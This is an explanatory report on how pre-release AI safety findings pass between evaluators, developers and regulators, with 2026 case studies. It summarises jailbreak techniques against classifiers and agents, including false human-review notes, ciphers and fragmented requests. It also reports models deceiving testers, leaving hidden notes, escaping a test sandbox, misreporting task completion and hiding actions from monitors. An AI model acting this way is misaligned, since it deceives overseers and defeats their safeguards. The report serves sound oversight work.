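# How AI safety test results and release decisions pass between evaluators, developers and regulators

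## Who tests, who builds, who decides, and what they tell each other

Advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, undergo safety tests before and after release. Three kinds of body take part. A developer trains the model and decides whether to release it. An evaluator tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and for weak protections against misuse. Evaluators include government institutes, non-profits, companies and teams inside the developers themselves. A regulator is a public authority that can demand information from a developer or restrict a model. The body that finds a problem often cannot fix it or stop a release, so it matters what these bodies tell each other, and when.

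### One release, from training to launch

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The launch was fairly ordinary, and the dates of the main exchanges are public.

Test results are first reported inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the model runs in sealed-off computer systems; internal deployment, when staff use it for practical work; and external deployment, when outsiders get it. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so the people who ran the tests must report to the people who decide each time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. The company can decide not to proceed, as it did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety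 standards.

The company's communication with outsiders began on 26 October, when SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, received access. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the same underlying model came in several configurations: one with every biological protection removed, one with only the automatic filters off, and some with the full protections that customers would get. Evaluators want versions with protections removed because refusals reveal little about what a model can do.

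SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. In a test about evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, the model refused only 2.1% of requests with the filters off. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November, and an updated version refused every request with the filters off. SecureBio sent OpenAI the final report on 13 November, four days before launch.

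The defect was limited, since the versions with full protections had refused every request throughout. But a user may trick the model past the filters, or the developer may switch them off for an approved customer. The exchange worked because SecureBio reported the defect early enough for OpenAI to fix it and for SecureBio to check the fix. If SecureBio had waited until the final report, the two would have had only four days to do both.

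Other evaluators also reported to OpenAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and the firm Irregular, which both tested hacking ability, and Sequitur Research, which tested biology. Sequitur found large improvements in biological ability while SecureBio found some gains and some losses, which left OpenAI to decide how to interpret the difference.

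On launch day OpenAI published an announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and a long technical account, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). SecureBio published its own summary on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch. A government may also be involved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its release (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). OpenAI took part voluntarily, and the White House has not published the rules of the review.

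### The basic terms

SecureBio did **pre-release testing**, in which outsiders examine a model before the developer offers it to the public. Much of its testing covered **safeguards**, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Training teaches the model to refuse, and separate automatic filters, called classifiers, block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offers a single model under two names with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research and high-risk security work, and an older model answers in its place. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for direct access.

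Safeguards hinder honest users, so developers keep adjusting them. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and describes the protection as equally robust. An outside evaluator who tested the older filters could not vouch for the newer ones without testing them too.

A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic has warned that making any model fully robust against jailbreaks is "probably impossible", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). If that is right, anyone deciding whether a model should be on sale needs to know how much a jailbreak unlocks and how hard it is to use, as well as that it exists. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* argues for a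 shared severity scale for this reason, and describes a first attempt at one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

A **system card** is the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests in it and states that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. During external testing, a partner watched Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed the partner's observation in the card, along with its own rating of the event as low in severity.

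**Trusted partners** are selected organisations that may use a model before the public does, or instead of it. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June 2026, it lifted some safeguards and offered the model to a few trusted partners. Who selects them varies. Anthropic set up that programme itself, whereas the government approved access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 "customer by customer", according to an Altman memo that Gold (2026) quotes in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Altman publicly objected to "the government picking the customers", but not to extensive testing, The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

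### Who can advise and who can compel

The developer decides whether to release a model unless someone with legal power intervenes. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model's capabilities had grown so much.

Independent evaluators can advise but cannot stop a launch. METR, a non-profit, studies how much models can do on their own, including in AI research. Its findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Either evaluator can decline to give a favourable assessment, or publish an unfavourable one if its agreement with the developer allows.

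UK AISI is a government body, yet it has no more power over a release than they do. It could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Transformer objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word, though OpenAI pointed to outside testers of its own. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government. Two months later the institute did test the model behind Fable 5.2. Its access to each model depends on the developer's consent.

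The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose newest name is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's page lists its duties as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. None of these duties lets it block a model, but the Commerce Department administers export controls. After an export control order on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. A developer that tells CAISI about a weakness is therefore telling part of a department that can restrict the model. That could make a cautious developer less frank, although the largest American developers have signed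 agreements with CAISI.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines and, as a last resort, restrict a model or take it off the European market. California's narrower Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose safety information but gives the state no power to approve or veto a release.

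### The kinds of message

A **finding** is a specific result of a test. It can come after release, and it can change during testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a CAISI team found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team at first believed that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

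Findings can reach the public in a **published report**, such as a system card or an evaluator's own paper. A **filing** is a document that a law requires the developer to give to a regulator. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for filings, which covers the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Governments send requests, orders, approvals and refusals, and the differences between them had large effects in 2026. A developer can legally refuse a request but not an order. In June the White House made a request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, and the Commerce Department, which has different powers, sent an order to Anthropic. Gold found confusion among developers about which agency was in charge.

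An **approval** means the developer may go ahead. Although the government's review of new models was voluntary, the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote publicly that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, in a post reproduced in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. A **refusal** means the developer may not go ahead, but in practice some answers fall between the two. The approval for Mythos 5 on 26 June covered only a set of American organisations, and Anthropic had to keep talking to the government about the rest.

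A **flaw report** describes a weakness that someone outside the developer has found in a released model, such as the one Amazon found in Fable 5. An **incident report** describes something that has already gone wrong, such as serious harm or a model escaping its controls.

| Message | Sender | Receiver | Voluntary or required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Evaluator | Developer; sometimes a government | Voluntary, or a matter of contract |
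| Published report | Developer or evaluator | The public | Voluntary for evaluators; California requires one from large developers |
| Filing | Developer | Regulator | Required in California and the EU |
| Request | Government | Developer | Voluntary to send, and the developer may decline |
| Approval | Government | Developer | No published US rule requires one |
| Refusal | Government | Developer | No published US rule requires one, or reasons for it |
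| Order | Regulator | Developer | The regulator chooses whether to send it; the developer must obey |
| Flaw report | User, researcher or another company | Developer; sometimes a government | Voluntary |
| Incident report | Developer | Regulator | Required for serious incidents in California and the EU; otherwise mostly voluntary |

Almost all the duties in the table fall on developers. Evaluators mostly report what their agreements allow, and the US government has not bound itself to any public rule about responding to what it is told.

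### How the testing agreements came about

The system grew out of promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made to the Biden White House in July 2023. They said they would have independent experts help test their models before release and would share information about risks with governments. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute later that year.

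In April 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together. The American institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August (the date is from MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*). By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a model from each company before its release.

In 2025 both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became CAISI in June. Lutnick presented the American change as a break with using national security as a pretext for regulation. Under its new remit, the centre became industry's main point of contact within the government, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science policy. Tom's Hardware judged in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government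 test AI models* that the centre's work changed little. The centre's newest name, CAISSI, fits a September 2026 order in which President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

California was moving towards legal duties in the same period. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after release. They reasoned that even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every serious failure, so the authorities need a way to learn of those that occur. The state passed its transparency law in September 2025.

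On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and staff from other agencies could join the tests. NIST credited the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but did not list the models or the improvements, so it is unclear how often a finding changed a release.

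The centre itself had no permanent basis in law, and a previous director, Collin Burns, had lost the post after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. The day before the announcement, reports had appeared that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, kept the review voluntary.

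## How test findings reach a developer before release, and what late findings change

NIST credited CAISI's agreements with improving products but did not name the improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about what government testers found in their models. Their system cards from 2026 also give some idea of how long outsiders had to test the models and what the developers did with the results.

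### The steps of the exchange

The developer starts by giving the evaluator a test version of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide this access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds partial views of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on new data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the inner workings. Deeper access makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but a careless or dishonest evaluator could also leak more. Developers often allow only black-box access.

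Test findings also depend on which version of the model evaluators receive. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI one version close to the launch model and another that refused less often. CAISI's specialists tested the model's hacking ability with both, using the second when the first refused.

Evaluators can share results before they finish testing. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. These dates are second-hand, from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who compiled a list of testing periods with an AI model's help and spot-checked it.

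The developer then decides whether it agrees that something is wrong. Before launching ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, OpenAI had 16 specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety try to extract dangerous biological help from it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the specialists made 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth a second look. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's own internal thresholds for biological risk. For each, OpenAI either patched the weakness or decided, on review, that its own rules allowed the content.

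Developers have few binding obligations to respond to a test finding in a particular way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. As a result, an evaluator who reports a serious finding usually cannot look up what the developer has promised to do about it. The scores measure only written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

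If the developer accepts the finding, it repairs the model or its safeguards, which can have side effects. In June 2026, Anthropic built a new filter against the technique that Amazon had reported in Fable 5. The filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Someone then has to try the attack again on the repaired version. Developers do part of this retesting themselves. For example, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure old weaknesses had not returned. An outside evaluator can also help, because the person who devised an attack is well placed to see whether a small variation still works.

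The developer writes the system card last. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers the work of SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular and Apollo Research in a few paragraphs each. Readers get only OpenAI's summary unless the evaluator publishes its own report, which depends on its agreement with OpenAI.

### Government tests of ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent before and after its launch. CAISI used early access to learn how the product was built, and attacked it in earnest after release. It found two security holes that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find them. It immediately reported a working attack to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within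 one business day.

That is very fast, but the product was already on sale. What CAISI learned from early access probably shortened the search, although early access did not directly produce the finding.

UK AISI started earlier, in May 2025, looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards, at first on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, it found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and promised to send UK AISI the updated system for more testing. That promise appears in the system card published on launch day, so at least part of the retesting was still to be done when the product went on sale.

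The collaboration continued until the release of GPT-5 in August. By then UK AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams had met about once a week. The reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, change how it enforced its policies, and retrain the filters. One group of flaws had let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. UK AISI found these flaws because it tested the whole product rather than the model alone.

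OpenAI showed UK AISI its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Without this help, a criminal would have found some of UK AISI's attacks much harder to develop. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged by the end that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. A universal attack still existed, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before they finished.

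In a smaller outside test, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent. It found three weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers of protection but not all.

Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI successive versions of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the testers found. In early versions, a false note that a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the filters. The testers also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into fragments that looked innocent separately. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness so general that Anthropic restructured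 its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

Anthropic spoke with the testers daily during critical phases. It gave them versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the filters' scores, so they could see how close each attempt had come to succeeding. But Anthropic did not publish how long repairs took. When it wrote its account, it was still using one recently found universal jailbreak to improve the safeguards.

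Both companies published these accounts on 12 September 2025 and had reasons to present the work favourably. NIST endorsed the accounts, crediting CAISI's research with concrete security improvements, and UK AISI also referred readers to them. There is therefore good evidence that these findings changed safeguards, but neither company reported that a finding had delayed a launch.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

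Anthropic hired Apollo Research in 2025 to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" and then gave it a chance to deceive the people in charge. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. The model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malicious programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo nevertheless concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

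Anthropic printed this advice in the system card and called the increase in such behaviour over the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning", though it noted that artificial details in the tests, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. Anthropic's main explanation was that the early version obeyed harmful instructions far too readily. It would even help plan terrorist attacks if told to in its system prompt, the standing instructions that developers and business customers can give a model. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. Anthropic restored the dataset, made several other rounds of changes and released a later version.

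Anthropic did not run Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios in its own automated tests, and judged from the results that the model behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to bring Apollo back. The same contributor praised the system card overall and criticised other companies more harshly for admitting less.

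The criticism seems fair. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the company's own tests support it, but repeating the Apollo tests that had produced the alarming result would have been the most direct check. It might also have revealed new problems, because a model that obeys almost any instruction will fail a deception test in obvious ways, and those failures can hide subtler ones until the developer fixes the main fault.

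The effect of Apollo's advice is harder to judge. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, but it already knew about the problem, and developers routinely replace early versions. Apollo's most certain contributions were independent confirmation of the problem and a public record of the warning.

### What breaks the exchange

One common difficulty is that the model changes after the test, as in the Opus 4 case. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, both slightly different from the version OpenAI released later that month. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences. Small changes often will not matter, but safeguards can depend on small settings, as UK AISI discovered with GPT-5.5.

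UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but then sent UK AISI a version with a configuration fault, so the institute could not check the final repair. OpenAI's other outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked the serious jailbreaks from their own campaigns, but this does not establish that it blocked UK AISI's attack.

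That repair was important because OpenAI was relying on its safeguards to make a general release acceptable. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 about as capable in cyberattacks as Mythos, the model Anthropic had kept from the public, or slightly less so. The evaluator who had broken the previous version did not check the repaired one, which most needed an outside check.

Missing information causes failures that are harder to notice. If a model does not answer a dangerous question, the evaluator needs to know whether it lacks the knowledge or was instructed not to answer. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information that help: what went into the training data, how the developer will set up the product, what its internal tests found, and which safeguards it uses. Even a little can help. METR once received only OpenAI's statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results,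 which at least made a large undisclosed disagreement less likely.

Developers have some reason to withhold information. Details such as a filter's exact threshold could help an attacker if an evaluator's knowledge of them leaked, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which files, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not take them away. They also suggest appointing one person to handle the evaluator's questions. In June 2026 Anthropic promised that technical staff would work beside government evaluators during tests, which should bring answers faster.

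A third problem is a lack of time. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with existing tools but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Evaluators in a hurry may also overstate a danger, because they have less chance to recheck a surprising result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most tests. However, a longer period makes the model more likely to change in the meantime. Evaluators could address this by studying early versions at length and saving a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

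### How many days outsiders had

In 2025, developers often gave evaluators much less than four weeks to test a model. METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5 and about three weeks for GPT-5. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". UK AISI had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

The 2026 figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 come from miclchen, those for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's system card, and those for GPT-6.2 Astra from SecureBio's own report.

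| Model and release | Evaluator | Time before release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic released the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One-week window | Anthropic released the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | First version 12 days before launch; shorter testing time | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio planned to retest the released model |
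| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | The institute had no pre-release findings to report |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from access to final report | OpenAI repaired a weakness and SecureBio checked it |

These are only the cases with public figures, and developers who give very short periods may be less inclined to publish them. The figures are also hard to compare, because a one-week window can contain two or three days of actual attacks, and a large team can do more in a week than a small one in a month. Still, none of the documented periods reached 20 business days.

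Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time. That was more honest than a confident report based on a few days' work, but Anthropic then had to decide on release without Apollo's judgement. A reader who sees Apollo's name in the system card could easily assume that Apollo found nothing alarming, when in fact it could not reach a conclusion.

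UK AISI missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute could still test the model later, but Ticong points out that it was not involved while Anthropic could still change the safeguards before launch.

### What the findings changed

In these cases, outside findings changed safeguards more clearly than they changed release dates. SecureBio's early report on GPT-6.2 Astra led to a repair, and so did UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Other findings led to no announced change. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published the figure and released the model. Overall, Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from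 a scheming model. But GPT-5.5 remarked more often than its predecessors that someone might be testing it, which complicates that finding because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, then released it in stages, beginning with a limited set of organisations (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for a similar reason. Neither company attributed its decision to a single outside finding. A developer can repair a gap in a filter within days but cannot easily remove a model's general skill at hacking, which may explain why hacking ability caused longer delays than filter gaps did.

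Some findings arrive, or at least become public, after the release decision. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI published an evaluation in which the model attacked software suppliers in simulations without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A finding that arrives after release can still lead to better monitoring, a repair or a warning to customers, but it is too late to prevent or delay the release.

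A staged release lets a developer leave part of the release decision open. A flaw found during a preview reaches fewer users, and the developer can fix it before opening the model to everyone. During the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI continued testing and promised to reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreak. It had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

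### An illustration: how long should a review last?

A longer review finds more flaws but keeps the model waiting. A simple model can show how the delay in reporting a finding affects the best length. This is an illustration, with assumed values rather than measured ones. The expected cost of a review lasting t days is:

c·t + p·L·e^(−(t−d)/τ)

- c is the cost of each day of waiting.
- p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw.
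- L is the loss if the developer releases it with that flaw.
- τ (tau) is the average number of days that evaluators need to find the flaw.
- d is the number of days that a finding then takes to reach the developer.

The product p·L is the expected loss without any review. The exponential is the share of flaws that the developer still does not know about on day t. It starts to fall only after day d, because no findings arrive before then.

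Each extra day costs c and removes about 1/τ of the remaining expected loss. The review should end when these are equal, which gives a best length of:

d + τ·ln(pL/(cτ))

Suppose evaluators need 15 days on average to find a serious flaw, and the expected loss equals the loss from waiting 100 days. The table compares findings that arrive at once with findings that arrive 10 days later. Total losses are in days of waiting.

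| Length of review | Flaws missed, no delay | Flaws missed, 10-day delay | Total cost, no delay | Total cost, 10-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 39% | 77% | 53 | 91 |
| 30 days | 14% | 26% | 44 | 56 |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 0.5% | 90 | 90 |

Of the three review lengths compared here, the best is 30 days, the maximum early access in the US government's voluntary review. The exact optimum is 28 days without a ten-day delay and 38 days with one. The delay nearly doubles the share of missed flaws whatever the length of the review, but it does the most harm in a short one. It leaves only four useful days in a 14-day review. With the delay, a 14-day review does better than the two longer ones only when the expected loss is equivalent to less than about 32 days of waiting, and in that case releasing the model with no review is better still.

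Higher stakes favour a longer review. If the expected loss were worth 1,000 days of waiting, the best length would be 63 days, or 73 if findings were delayed. A 90-day review becomes better than a 30-day one when the expected loss passes about 450 days of waiting, or about 230 if findings take ten days to arrive.

Ten days is a plausible value for d if d includes the repair, and it arguably should, because a finding is of little use until the developer has acted on it. The report itself can be immediate, as CAISI's was for its attack on ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI took seven days to send SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. Confirming the finding beforehand and retesting afterwards could easily bring the total to ten.

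The model wrongly treats all flaws as equally hard to find. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so the search took very little of the available time, and it was the check on the repair that failed. Other systems take far longer to break. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. If τ doubled to 30 days, a 30-day review with no delay would miss 37% of flaws instead of 14%. When flaws vary in difficulty, a short review catches the easy ones, but even a long review misses more than the table suggests.

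It also leaves out failed repairs and changes to the model, either of which can send evaluators back to an earlier step. It does not account for a staged release, which reduces what is lost by waiting and the harm from a flaw that evaluators missed.

The model also adds together losses that fall on different people. The developer bears much of the loss from delay through lost sales, while serious misuse of the AI system would mostly harm others. If the expected loss from misuse is equivalent to 1,000 days of delay but the developer counts only a tenth of it, the developer would choose a 28-day review when 63 days would be best overall. Delay can also hurt the public. OpenAI argued for broad access to GPT-5.6 partly because its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, a longer review would have delayed a useful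 tool for people who defend computer systems.

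## What outside evaluators may report, and to whom

Evaluators who find a flaw may be free to tell only the developer. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. They found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended.

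METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the patches. Both said they expected more openness next time.

### What the agreements control

An evaluator's agreement with the developer sets out what the evaluator must keep confidential. Many agreements also let the developer check a draft of the report for errors and confidential information. The developer may then ask for redactions, or for a delay while it fixes a flaw the evaluator found. If the agreement gives it a veto, the developer can block publication.

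Redaction can be fairly harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its public evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review this kind of document, which METR had not intended as formal oversight.

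An evaluator's right to publish is also different from a right to inform a regulator or the developer's board. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model may need evidence that the developer removed from the published report. Directors who hear about a test only from managers may not learn that the evaluator disagreed with those managers.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and promised to bring outside evaluators into the company as a first step. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. These evaluators, known as embedded assessors, are meant to have access close to that of an employee.

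Anthropic announced its first such arrangement a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

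Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design) remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the embedded team also does not share its work with other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

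METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, because METR could object publicly.

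The other evaluators have weaker rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review.

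These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The comparison holds for access, but a bank examiner works for an authority with legal power over the bank, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement and its only recourse is to publish what it finds.

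### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Each assessor has a separate question to answer. Transluce, a research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, is the most detailed public account of the terms and quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

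Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

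OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

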